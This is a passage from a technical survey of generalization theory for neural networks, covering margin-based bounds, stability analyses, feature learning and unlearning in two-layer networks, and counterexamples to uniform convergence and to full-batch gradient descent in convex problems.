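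Ji and Telgarsky proved that when the labels are random, the margin is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9. The error bound then exceeds 1, so it correctly gives no guarantee.

The constants are large even for the easiest data. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, a million examples, a target training loss of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 2.5 billion neurons and bounds the test error by 0.81, which is higher than the error of random guessing. With 100 million examples the bound is 0.10. A one-pass version needs order $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples for a test error of $\varepsilon$, instead of $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^2)$. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these expressions equal $10^4$ and $10^8$.

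### Deeper networks and faster rates

In a deep network, a change in one layer alters the inputs of every later layer, and simple bounds on this effect grow exponentially with the number of layers $L$. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, avoid this growth by first controlling the layers on a finite grid of inputs. This requires a width $m$ proportional only to the logarithm of the grid's size, so the grid can be exponentially fine in $L$. Close to the starting weights, each layer's output then changes by at most order $L^2/\sqrt m$ times the movement of the weights, up to logarithmic factors.

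They also improve the rate from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$. For a smooth loss, the gap between population and empirical risk at $W$ is at most about $\sqrt{\hat F(W)}\,\mathfrak R+\mathfrak R^2$, where $\mathfrak R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the networks near initialisation. When training brings $\hat F(W)$ down to order $1/n$ and $\mathfrak R$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, both terms are of order $1/n$.

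Li and colleagues compare their result with earlier ones. Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu (2021) extended the two-layer theorem to deep ReLU networks. Taheri and colleagues (2025) obtained a rate of $1/n$ for deep networks with smooth activations, and Lei, Wang, Ying and Zhou (2026) obtained the same rate for two-layer ReLU networks. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Network | Width | Error bound |
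|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU | $1/\gamma^8$ | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$ |
| Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu | deep ReLU | $L^{22}/\gamma^8$ | $L^{3/2}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ if very wide |
| Taheri and colleagues | deep, smooth | $1/\gamma^{6L+4}$ | $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Li and colleagues | deep ReLU | $n^3d\,L^{16}/\gamma^8$ | $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Lei, Wang, Ying and Zhou | two-layer ReLU | $1/\gamma^8$ | $1/(\gamma^2n)$ |

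The width given for Li and colleagues comes from their theorem on the population risk. In their own comparison they list $L^{16}/\gamma^8$, which is enough only for the training loss. For three layers, 10,000 examples and input dimension 100, $n^3dL^{16}$ is about $4\times10^{21}$ before including the factor for the margin. The error also depends on depth through $L^6/n$, which is already 1 with ten layers and a million examples.

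For regression, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* that deep ReLU networks reach the best possible rate for kernel methods, $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+c)}$. Here $\beta$ is the smoothness of the target, and the capacity $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's features are. Part of the proof bounds the difference between the kernel of a finite network and its infinite-width limit by a term of order $\sqrt{dL}/m^{1/6}$. Ignoring constants, bringing this bound down to 0.1 with $d=100$ and $L=3$ requires $m\approx3\times10^{13}$ neurons.

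### What staying near the start costs

This kind of proof can guarantee at most the performance of a kernel method, because it works by showing that the network behaves like one. The features stay as they were at random initialisation, so the network does not learn which directions of the input matter.

A standard test case is *noisy 2-XOR* data. The label is $+1$ if the first of two coordinates is nonzero and $-1$ if the second is, and the other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. Ji and Telgarsky showed that the margin is at least $1/(60d)$, which gives a sample size of order $d^2$ for the infinite-width kernel. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that no classifier based on this kernel can succeed with fewer samples, up to logarithmic factors, even though only two coordinates determine the label.

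Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 128 neurons on this data and found a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$. This agrees with the theory's rate, but the evidence is limited. One of their two experiments used $d=6$, where the distribution has only 64 distinct inputs. The networks were also far narrower than the theory requires, since $1/\gamma^8$ could be as large as $3\times10^{20}$ at $d=6$. For this type of proof, the required width must depend to some extent on the margin. Ji and Telgarsky showed that with at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ neurons, the starting features fail to separate certain sets of four examples with probability at least one half.

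Allen-Zhu and Li proved in 2019 that a three-layer residual network can learn some functions with much lower test error than any kernel method given the same number of examples.

### Extending the single-neuron inequality

The inequality for $\langle\nabla\hat F(W_t),W_t-\bar W\rangle$ above is an instance of proxy convexity, the condition $\langle\nabla f(w),w-v\rangle\ge g(w)-h(v)$ that Frei and Gu abstracted from the single neuron. They proved a general theorem about it. If in addition $\|\nabla f(w)\|^2\le2\Lambda g(w)$ for some constant $\Lambda$, then gradient descent with step size $\eta\le1/(2\Lambda)$ finds an iterate with

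$$g(w_t)\le(1+2\eta\Lambda)\,h(v)+\varepsilon$$

within $\|w_0-v\|^2/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps, from any starting point. The proof is the distance argument used for the single neuron. For wide ReLU networks, $g$ is the training loss itself and $h$ is small, but only while the weights stay near their start.

Frei and Gu also treat networks whose weights may move far, using a relaxed form of gradient domination in which a small gradient guarantees a small value of a proxy. The argument is short for inputs of norm at most 1. Let the activation be a smoothed leaky ReLU with slope between $c>0$ and 1, and let $u$ be a unit vector such that the linear classifier $\mathrm{sign}(u^\top x)$ is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the training examples. Let $V$ be the unit direction in weight space that moves neuron $s$ along $a_su/\sqrt m$. Moving along $V$ changes the output at $x$ at a rate of $u^\top x$ times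 the average slope of the neurons. The slopes are positive, so this rate has the sign of $u^\top x$ for all weights.

The logistic loss gives example $i$ the weight $g_i=1/(1+e^{y_if(x_i)})$ in the gradient, which is at least ½ if the network misclassifies the example. Let $\hat g$ be the average of the $g_i$, and suppose that at most a fraction $K\kappa$ of the inputs lie within $\kappa$ of the linear classifier's boundary. Examples that the linear classifier gets right by more than $\kappa$ each contribute at least $c\kappa g_i$, and the others can do only limited damage, so

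$$\|\nabla\hat F(W)\|\ge-\langle\nabla\hat F(W),V\rangle\ge c\kappa\,(\hat g-K\kappa-p)-p .$$

At a stationary point the left-hand side is zero, and choosing $\kappa=\sqrt{p/(cK)}$ shows that the network misclassifies at most a fraction $2p+4\sqrt{Kp/c}$ of the training examples. This bound holds at every stationary point and for every width, so it is a landscape result and does not require the weights to stay near their initial values. Frei and Gu obtain a bound of the same order, $\sqrt p$, for well-behaved input distributions. In 2021, Frei, Cao and Gu gave a related guarantee on new data for leaky ReLU networks of any width trained by stochastic gradient descent.

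This argument does not extend to general data. With $c=\tfrac12$, $K=1$ and a linear classifier that is wrong on one example in 10,000, the bound allows the network to be wrong on 5.7% of examples. On noisy 2-XOR data, reversing the sign of an input never changes its label but always reverses the linear prediction, so every linear classifier of this form is wrong half the time and the bound is vacuous.

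### Algorithmic stability

Stability arguments compare two training runs instead of considering a set of weights. An algorithm is *uniformly stable* with parameter $\beta$ if replacing one training example changes its expected loss on any example by at most $\beta$. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this definition in 2002, and Hardt, Recht and Singer applied it to stochastic gradient descent in 2016. Later work has used it for other training methods. For example, *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) applies it to a second-order method for deep networks.

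Stability controls the gap between population and empirical risk through an exchange of examples. Let $W$ be the weights trained on the sample, and $W^{(i)}$ the weights trained after a fresh example $\tilde z_i$ has replaced the $i$-th one. Since $W$ is independent of $\tilde z_i$, its expected loss on $\tilde z_i$ is the expected population risk. But $W^{(i)}$ has trained on $\tilde z_i$, so its expected loss there equals the expected loss of $W$ on its own $i$-th example. Averaging over $i$ gives

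$$\mathbb E\big[F(W)-\hat F(W)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(W;\tilde z_i)-\ell(W^{(i)};\tilde z_i)\big]\le\beta .$$

The number of weights does not appear.

To bound $\beta$ for full-batch gradient descent, start two runs at the same point with the same step size, on samples that differ only in example $i$. Suppose the gradient of the loss on one example has norm at most $G$. Suppose also that the training loss on the shared examples has curvature between $-\epsilon$ and $2/\eta$ in every direction. Let $H$ be its Hessian averaged over the segment between the two weight vectors. Then

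$$w_{t+1}-w'_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)(w_t-w'_t)-\frac\eta n\big(\nabla\ell_i(w_t)-\nabla\ell'_i(w'_t)\big).$$

The matrix $I-\eta H$ stretches a vector by a factor of at most $1+\eta\epsilon$, and the last term has norm at most $2\eta G/n$. The distance $D_t$ between the runs therefore satisfies $D_{t+1}\le(1+\eta\epsilon)D_t+2\eta G/n$ with $D_0=0$. Summing the geometric series gives

$$D_T\le\frac{2\eta G}n\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1+\eta\epsilon)^t=\frac{2G}{n\epsilon}\big((1+\eta\epsilon)^T-1\big),$$

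and the loss on any example differs by at most $G\,D_T$.

With $G=1$, $\eta T=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the prefactor is 0.02 and $(1+\eta\epsilon)^T$ is at most $e$, so the distance is at most 0.034. The same number bounds the expected gap between population and empirical risk. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the distance bound becomes $2G\eta T/n$, or 0.02 here. This agrees with the result for convex losses, which *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives as $2G^2/n$ times the sum of the step sizes. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the distance bound is 44, which is too large to be useful. The bound is informative only while $\epsilon\eta T$ is at most a few units.

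The leave-one-out proofs for phase retrieval use the same recursion, but they compare the gap with a growing signal. A stability proof has no such signal, so it must keep $\epsilon$ small.

### Why width makes networks stable

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained a small $\epsilon$ from the width. They study two-layer networks with squared loss, the output scale $1/\sqrt m$ and a smooth activation. The Hessian of the loss on one example is

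$$\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+(f-y)\,\nabla^2f .$$

The first term never has negative curvature. The second is block diagonal, and neuron $s$ contributes the block $\pm\sigma''(w_s^\top x)\,xx^\top/\sqrt m$, so for inputs of norm at most 1 the curvature is no lower than $-|f-y|\max|\sigma''|/\sqrt m$. For the logistic function, $\max|\sigma''|$ is 0.096, so a network with 100 neurons has $\epsilon\le0.01$ if prediction errors stay below 1.

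The errors must be small everywhere on the segment between the two runs. Richards and Kuzborskij bound the length of that segment by a constant times $\sqrt{\eta T}$, which gives $\epsilon$ of order $\sqrt{\eta T/m}$. Keeping $\epsilon\eta T$ below a constant then requires $m$ of order $(\eta T)^3$. For a logistic network with $\eta T=100$ and inputs and initial losses of at most 1, their explicit condition requires about 1.7 million neurons.

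Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, noticed that this estimate does not use the fact that the two runs stay close, which the proof goes on to establish. Bounding the distance between the runs by order $(\eta T)^{3/2}/n$ reduces the required width to order $(\eta T)^5/n^2+(\eta T)^2$. For $\eta T=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is about 10,000 instead of a million, ignoring constants.

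They also use a sharper link between distance and risk. If the loss has curvature at most $\rho$ and $D$ is the root-mean-square distance between the runs, the expected gap is at most

$$\tfrac12\rho D^2+D\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathbb E[\hat F(W)]} .$$

With $\rho=1$, $D=0.034$ and an expected training loss of 0.001, this is 0.002 instead of 0.034. The bound is therefore tighter for networks that fit their training data well.

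### Early stopping with noisy labels

A small gap is only half of a guarantee, since the training loss also has to fall. Hardt and colleagues kept nonconvex runs stable by shrinking the steps as $1/t$, and Richards and Kuzborskij point out that the resulting bounds do not ensure that the training loss becomes small. With a constant step size and enough width, they show instead that the expected population risk is at most

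$$\Big(1+C\,\frac{\eta T}n\Big(1+\frac{\eta T}n\Big)\Big)\;\mathbb E\min_W\Big[\hat F(W)+O\Big(\frac{\|W-W_0\|^2}{\eta T}\Big)\Big].$$

The minimum is attained by a network that fits the data without lying far from the initialisation. When the labels are noisy, we can take $W$ to be a network that reaches the noise floor, the smallest possible population risk. Longer training lowers the distance term, which is of order $1/(\eta T)$, but raises the factor $1+C\eta T/n$ that multiplies the noise floor. The two effects balance when $\eta T$ is of order $\sqrt n$, which gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. With noisy labels, the learner therefore reaches the noise floor as $n$ grows only if it stops early. Without noise, the noise floor is zero, so the learner can train until $\eta T$ is of order $n$ and obtain a rate of $1/n$.

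The full risk bound of Richards and Kuzborskij requires a width of order $(\eta T)^5$, because the optimisation error must also be bounded despite the negative curvature. Lei and colleagues reduced this to $(\eta T)^3$, which lowers the width from $10^{10}$ to $10^6$ for 10,000 noisy examples and $\eta T=100$. They also analysed stochastic gradient descent that samples from the training set, which reaches the same rate with about 10,000 single-example gradients instead of a million.

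The width condition confines the network to nearly linear behaviour, although the tangent kernel appears in neither proof and Richards and Kuzborskij recover a kernel bound as a special case. If the training loss starts at ½ or less, gradient descent moves the weights by a total distance of at most $\sqrt{\eta T}$. For a logistic network with $\eta T=100$ and a million neurons, the part of the output that is not linear in this movement is then at most 0.005. The network therefore has little room to learn features within the range of these theorems. The bounds also make the allowed training time depend on the width, hold only on average over samples, and exclude the ReLU, for which $\sigma''$ is infinite at zero. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), stability analysis has so far had limited success for deep networks.

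### Learning first and overfitting later

A network that does learn features needs a different scale. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^ma_s\,\sigma(w_s^\top x),$$

where gradient flow trains both layers and keeps each $w_s$ at length 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a single-index model with noise, whose link has a linear component. The number of examples per first-layer weight, $\alpha=n/(md)$, stays fixed. In their main example it is 0.3, so the network has more than three weights per example.

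The factor $1/m$ replaces $1/\sqrt m$, and this changes what happens. If every $a_s$ starts at a constant such as 1, the neurons have to turn by a constant amount to fit the signal. The calculation then gives three stages, with time in units that make the first stage take constant time:

- Up to constant times, the neurons turn towards the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, and the second-layer weights stay of constant size. In the simplest matched case, the test error reaches the noise floor.
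- For times well above 1 but well below $m$, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
- From times of order $m$, the second-layer weights grow to order $\sqrt m$ and the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises. The overlap of the neurons with the hidden direction falls to order $1/\sqrt m$, which Montanari and Urbani call *feature unlearning*.

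Rademacher complexity explains why the network cannot overfit until its second-layer weights grow. If these weights $a_s$ have average absolute value $A$ and the activation has slope at most 1, the complexity of the network is at most of order $A\sqrt{d/n}=A/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, as Bartlett proved in 1996. Fitting noise of standard deviation $\tau$ requires a complexity of at least $\tau$, so $A$ must reach about $\tau\sqrt{\alpha m}$. With $\tau=\alpha=0.3$, that is 1.6 for 100 neurons and 16 for 10,000. In the calculation, the second-layer weights grow at a rate of only order $1/m$ after the signal phase. Larger networks with the same $\alpha$ therefore overfit later, although they have more weights.

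Starting the $a_s$ at order $\sqrt m$ gives the near-initialisation regime again. The test error first falls to that of the best linear approximation to the target. The neurons then turn substantially, but only in directions perpendicular to the hidden direction, and the test error does not improve. If the initial scale is large enough, the network fits the noise in this second phase.

Most of this picture comes from a calculation in the style of statistical physics, which replaces each example's error, as a function of the weights, by a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. Simulations of real two-layer networks with $d=200$ followed the predicted curves closely. Montanari and Urbani also proved part of the picture without the approximation. For Lipschitz links and bounded Lipschitz activations, they showed that $|a_s|$ is at most $a_0+a_1t$ at time $t$, where $a_0$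 bounds the starting values and $a_1$ is a constant. Uniform convergence over all networks with second-layer weights in that range then gives

$$F(t)-\hat F(t)\le\frac{C\,(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

As for the single neuron, the proof applies uniform convergence over a set determined by the trajectory, but here the set grows with time. The generalisation gap is provably small for times well below $m^{1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons and constants ignored, that is a time of 10, whereas the calculation predicts overfitting only around time 10,000.

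A guarantee of this kind holds at a particular stopping time. The training loss is minimised at the end of the third stage, when the network has fitted the noise and its test error is that of a kernel method. According to the calculation, the best time to stop is the end of the first stage, which a learner can look for with held-out data. The guarantee requires a narrow data model and a run that ends before the training loss reaches zero.

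### When the order is different

Feature unlearning does not always happen. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) analysed infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with large batches. The first layer quickly aligns with the data, while the second changes slowly in a direction that determines whether the network loses its features. A strong leading nonlinear term in the data promotes unlearning, and the initial scale of the second-layer weights can prevent or weaken it.

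Overfitting can also come before generalisation, as in the grokking runs of Montanari and Wang. They use an even link, whereas Montanari and Urbani use links with a linear component, which provides a signal from the first step. The delay in the grokking runs is modest at realistic sizes because it grows only as $\log d$.

The separation can be much wider. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which gradient flow on a regularised loss first fits the training data and then learns the useful feature over a time of order $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 0.01, the second phase takes on the order of 100 times as long as the first. If training stops as soon as the training loss is low, the network has not yet learned anything that carries over to new data.

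## Counterexamples to each approach

Most guarantees for wide networks use uniform convergence over the weights that training can reach, and they improve as that set shrinks. However, shrinking the set does not always give a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems in which gradient descent learns well but no set that usually contains its output gives a useful bound.

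### The smallest possible set

A set of weights helps only if it contains the trained weights for most samples. To find the smallest such set, Nagarajan and Kolter choose a collection $\mathcal S$ of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$. They keep only the weights $w_S$ that the algorithm produces on samples $S$ in the collection. Their *tightest algorithm-dependent bound* is

$$\varepsilon_{\rm alg}=\min_{\mathcal S}\;\sup_{S,S'\in\mathcal S}\big|F(w_{S})-\hat F_{S'}(w_{S})\big| ,$$

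where $F$ and $\hat F_{S'}$ are now the misclassification rates on new examples and on the sample $S'$. The bound compares each classifier with every sample in the collection, including samples on which the algorithm did not train it.

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example has one signal coordinate and $d$ noise coordinates. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the signal is $2y/\sqrt n$. The noise $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance $32/d$ in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each of the $n$ training examples to increase $y\,w^\top x$. Its final weights are $2\sqrt n$ on the signal and $\sum_i y_i\xi_i$ on the noise. The values of $y\,w^\top x$ for 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates are given below.

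| Example | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the training sample | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| new | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| from the training sample, noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier is wrong on about 4 in 100,000 new examples. But if we reverse the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label alone, the classifier is wrong on every modified example.

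The Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. The samples therefore come in equally likely pairs, and any collection with probability above one half must contain both members of some pair. The classifier trained on one sample in that pair has a test error near 0 but an error of 1 on the other sample. So $\varepsilon_{\rm alg}$ is at least 0.9999. Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for $\delta\le\tfrac14$ whenever $d$ is larger than $n$ by a logarithmic factor.

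A norm-based bound fails here for the more familiar reason that the norm of the weights grows with the sample size $n$. The weights have norm $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have norm about 5.7, and the training outputs are about 36, so the usual Rademacher bound for linear classifiers is about 1.9 at every sample size. The single-neuron proof of Frei and colleagues avoids this problem because its weights stay in a ball of radius 1 however large the sample is.

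The argument applies only to two-sided bounds. Every classifier in the set has a test error below 0.0001, so only $\hat F-F$ is ever large. A guarantee on new data requires only an upper bound on $F-\hat F$, but symmetrisation bounds both differences together, because reversing all the random signs leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

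### Two spheres and a ReLU network

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network, on data without separate noise coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and one class is uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, using stochastic gradient descent with step size 0.1 and batches of 64. They stopped training once the network classified 99% of the examples with a margin of at least 10.

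The network's test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training input to the other sphere, along the line through the centre, and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified all of it, even when trained on about 60,000 points. The learned boundary lies between the spheres in most places but bulges around each training input far enough to enclose the nearest point on the other sphere. This failure was observed in trained networks, whereas the linear one is proved.

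A separate experiment tested previously published bounds on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network had five layers of width 1,024 and was trained on one example at a time. For every tenfold increase in the training set size $n$, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8. The main cause was the product of the layers' largest singular values, which grew in proportion to $n$. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so their growth depends on how the network is trained.

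Nagarajan and Kolter state that their results do not cover gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on the size of the weights. Uniform convergence might still work there.

### Bounding a substitute predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the bound need not apply to the trained predictor itself. They choose a *surrogate* $Q$, a predictor that behaves similarly but depends less on the sample, and write

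$$\mathbb E[F(w_S)-\hat F(w_S)]=\mathbb E[F(w_S)-F(Q)]+\mathbb E[F(Q)-\hat F(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat F(Q)-\hat F(w_S)] .$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term.

In the linear example, the obvious surrogate keeps the signal weight and sets the noise weights to zero. It makes no errors, so the last two terms vanish. The remaining term comes from the Gaussian calculation in the table. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated this surrogate and objected that a bound on it does not fully explain why the original classifier works.

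Negrea and colleagues also show how to remove the first term. They erase part of the training data and let $Q$ be the random predictor that results from redrawing the erased part and training again. On average, $Q$ has the same population risk as the original predictor. It usually fits the sample slightly worse, but it comes from a simpler class.

They test the surrogate approach on a simplified version of the reversed-noise example. Inputs are random strings of $d$ bits, and flipping every bit of an input changes its label. The learned predictor is correct everywhere except on the flipped copies of its training inputs. Its risk is at most $n/2^d$, but it errs on the entire flipped sample, so two-sided uniform convergence fails. The surrogate is obtained by erasing the first $k$ bits of every training input. This reduces the expected error on the flipped sample from 1 to about $2^{-k}$, and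 uniform convergence holds for the surrogate's class once $2^k$ is well above $n\sqrt d$. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits, erasing 20 bits gives a bound of 0.014 on the generalisation gap of the original predictor.

The true risk in that problem is below $10^{-26}$ and follows in one line from the definition of the predictor, so the example tests the method but gives no new result about the predictor. Their other, more substantial application is a linear regression with more weights than examples, which fits noisy labels using the solution of smallest norm. Its training error is zero, while its risk is at least the noise variance $s^2$. Negrea and colleagues prove that no set containing the solution with probability above two thirds has a worst-case gap that settles at or below $1.5\,s^2$. But the risk tends to $s^2$ under a condition that Bartlett, Long and co-authors called *benign*, which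 requires enough low-variance directions to absorb the noise.

Here the surrogate is the solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence holds over its class at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$, and a direct matrix calculation by Bartlett and co-authors bounds how much the noise increases the risk. The final result is essentially Bartlett and co-authors' theorem, under the same condition. Negrea and colleagues first claimed a weaker condition but withdrew it after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error. Their defence therefore shows that uniform convergence can be used for part of a proof about an overfitted model, but both applications required knowing in advance which part of the predictor was harmless.

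### Margins that are large but not large enough

The two-sided loophole closes if the bound must work for more than one distribution. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) requires this because a learner does not know the true signal direction in advance. Its results concern the *margin*, the smallest value of $y\,w^\top x$ over the training sample for weights of norm 1.

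In their linear setting, an input is $y\mu$ plus noise, where $\mu$ is a hidden unit vector and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction orthogonal to $\mu$. The signal direction $\mu$ has margin 1. If $\xi_i$ is the noise in example $i$, the memorising direction is the unit vector proportional to $\sum_iy_i\xi_i$, and its margin is about $1/\sqrt\kappa$, with $\kappa=n/(d\sigma^2)$. The maximum-margin classifier combines these two unit vectors with weights proportional to their margins.

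Suppose $n=1000$, $d=10^6$ and $\sigma^2=0.004$, so that $\kappa=\tfrac14$ and the memorising direction has margin 2. The best mixture gives the signal weight 0.447 and the memorising direction weight 0.894. Its margin is 2.24, 80% of which comes from memorising. On a new example the signal still contributes 0.447, while the memorising part contributes only noise with standard deviation 0.057, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

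If the signal had pointed the other way, with the same noise and labels, the algorithm would have put weight $-0.447$ on the signal and kept the weight 0.894 on memorising. On the original sample this classifier has margin $1.79-0.45=1.34$ and makes no errors, but it is wrong on nearly all new examples from the original distribution. Any set that contains the classifiers learned for both signal directions includes this one, so even a one-sided uniform bound over the set is close to 1.

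The same pair is also a counterexample to the classical margin bounds, which limit the gap to a constant $C$ divided by the $p$-th power of the margin. To be valid for the bad classifier, $C/1.34^p$ must be about 1 or more. The bound for the maximum-margin classifier is then at least about $0.6^p$, which is 0.6 for $p=1$ and 0.36 for $p=2$, although its true error is nearly zero. Glasgow and colleagues prove that every classifier whose margin is within a small constant fraction of the maximum has a small test error. The example shows that this guarantee does not extend to classifiers with 60% of the maximum margin.

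These results also limit the exception for regularised training. Minimising the logistic loss with a very weak penalty on $\|w\|^2$ leads to the maximum-margin classifier, so uniform convergence still fails here under weak regularisation. Preferring small weights would not remove the memorising part either, because reaching margin 1 takes a weight vector of length ½ along the memorising direction but length 1 along the signal.

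Glasgow and colleagues extend the theorem to a two-layer network on a version of the noisy XOR data. With the activation $\max(0,z)^h$, generalisation begins at $\kappa=2^{1+2/h}-4$, while uniform convergence fails below $\kappa=4$. For $h=1.5$, the network therefore generalises without uniform convergence when $\kappa$ is between 1.04 and 4. For the ordinary ReLU, $h=1$, both thresholds equal 4, so there is no such range. The theorem also requires clean labels and an input dimension several times larger than $n$. It assumes a near-maximal margin, which gradient descent reaches in the limit for linear classifiers but may not reach on a nonconvex loss.

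### Gradient descent that overfits a convex problem

Trajectory analysis can avoid large sets of weights, but it can prove a good result only if gradient descent achieves one. Counterexamples exist even when every loss is convex, so local minima cannot be the problem. The standard framework is *stochastic convex optimisation*, in which the loss on each example is convex in $w$, its slope is bounded by a constant, and the weights stay in the unit ball.

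One-pass stochastic gradient descent always works in this framework. It uses each example only once, so the distance argument for the single neuron applies directly to the population risk. If slopes are at most 1 and the step size is $1/\sqrt n$, the average of the iterates has expected excess risk at most $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples.

For full-batch gradient descent, the distance argument bounds only the training loss. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, built a problem in which the population risk stays high. In a simplified version, an example $z$ is a list of $d$ random bits and its loss is

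$$\sum_kz(k)\,w(k)^2+\gamma\,v_z^\top w+\max\big(0,\max_kw(k)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is tiny and $v_z(k)$ is $-1$ if $z(k)=0$ and $n$ if $z(k)=1$.

Call a coordinate *bad* if its bit is 0 in all $n$ examples. The training sample never penalises a bad coordinate, but a new example does so half of the time. When $d$ is much larger than $2^n$, there are many bad coordinates. Gradient descent then moves as follows:

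- The average of the $v_z$ is negative exactly on the bad coordinates, so the first step makes these slightly positive and all others slightly negative.
- The maximum now picks out a bad coordinate, and the next step lowers it by $\eta$. The coordinate is then negative, and the maximum moves on to another bad one.
- After $T$ steps, about $T$ bad coordinates equal $-\eta$. The training loss is practically zero and the population risk is $\tfrac12\eta^2T$.

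With the usual choice $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, the population risk is ½, while zero weights have a risk of 0. The full construction replaces the sum of squares with roughly its square root, which gives an excess risk of order $\eta\sqrt T$.

One-pass descent on the same losses also lowers one coordinate per step. That coordinate's bit has been 0 in every example so far, but about half of the later examples penalise the coordinate and push it back towards zero. Roughly balancing the two effects gives a population risk of about $\eta/4$, or 0.0025 for 10,000 examples. Full-batch descent lacks this correction because it uses no new examples.

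### Bringing the dimension down

The theorem for this construction requires about 670 million weights when $n=T=20$, and each further example doubles that number. Feldman had shown in 2016 that bad empirical minimisers exist in a dimension proportional to $n$. In a version of Feldman's construction, there are $2n$ possible examples, and every subset $A$ of them has its own unit vector $u_A$ in $4n$ dimensions, with no two of these vectors too closely aligned. The loss on an example is the larger of a fixed floor and the maximum inner product of $w$ with any $u_A$ whose subset contains that example. A sample of $n$ contains at most half of the possible examples. If $A$ is the set of examples outside the sample, then $w=u_A$ has the minimum training loss but a high loss on every example in $A$.

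Zero generalises well and is also an empirical minimiser of this loss, so gradient descent started there does not move. A counterexample has to steer it towards $u_A$ using a loss function that does not depend on which examples are in the sample. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) does this in a dimension of order $n^2$. Added terms in the loss record the sample in the weights, and later gradients decode the record into a bad direction. The construction uses a separate copy of Feldman's problem for each step so that successive steps do not interfere. The loss is also differentiable, so the failure does not depend on which subgradient is used at a kink.

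The same technique can be used to prove that one-pass descent, run with the step size $1/\sqrt n$ that makes its population risk nearly optimal, can end with a training loss a constant above the minimum. Comparing the two algorithms by training loss would then favour the one with the worse population risk.

Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, brought the dimension down to order $n$. For $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ and $T$ up to order $n^{1.5}$, the excess risk of full-batch gradient descent can be of order

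$$\min\Big(\frac dn+\frac1{\sqrt n},\,1\Big).$$

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff had proved that no empirical minimiser does worse than this, up to logarithmic factors. So in the worst case, gradient descent with common settings does no better than the worst empirical minimiser.

A different step size avoids the problem. In 2020, Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar used algorithmic stability to prove that the excess risk is at most of order $\eta\sqrt T+1/(\eta T)+\eta T/n$. With $\eta=n^{-3/2}$ and $T=n^2$, all three terms equal $1/\sqrt n$. This choice requires more computation, as the table shows for 1,000 examples.

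| Method | Step size | Steps | Single-example gradients | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | $1/\sqrt n$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Full batch, common settings | $1/\sqrt n$ | 1,000 | $10^6$ | order $d/n+1/\sqrt n$ |
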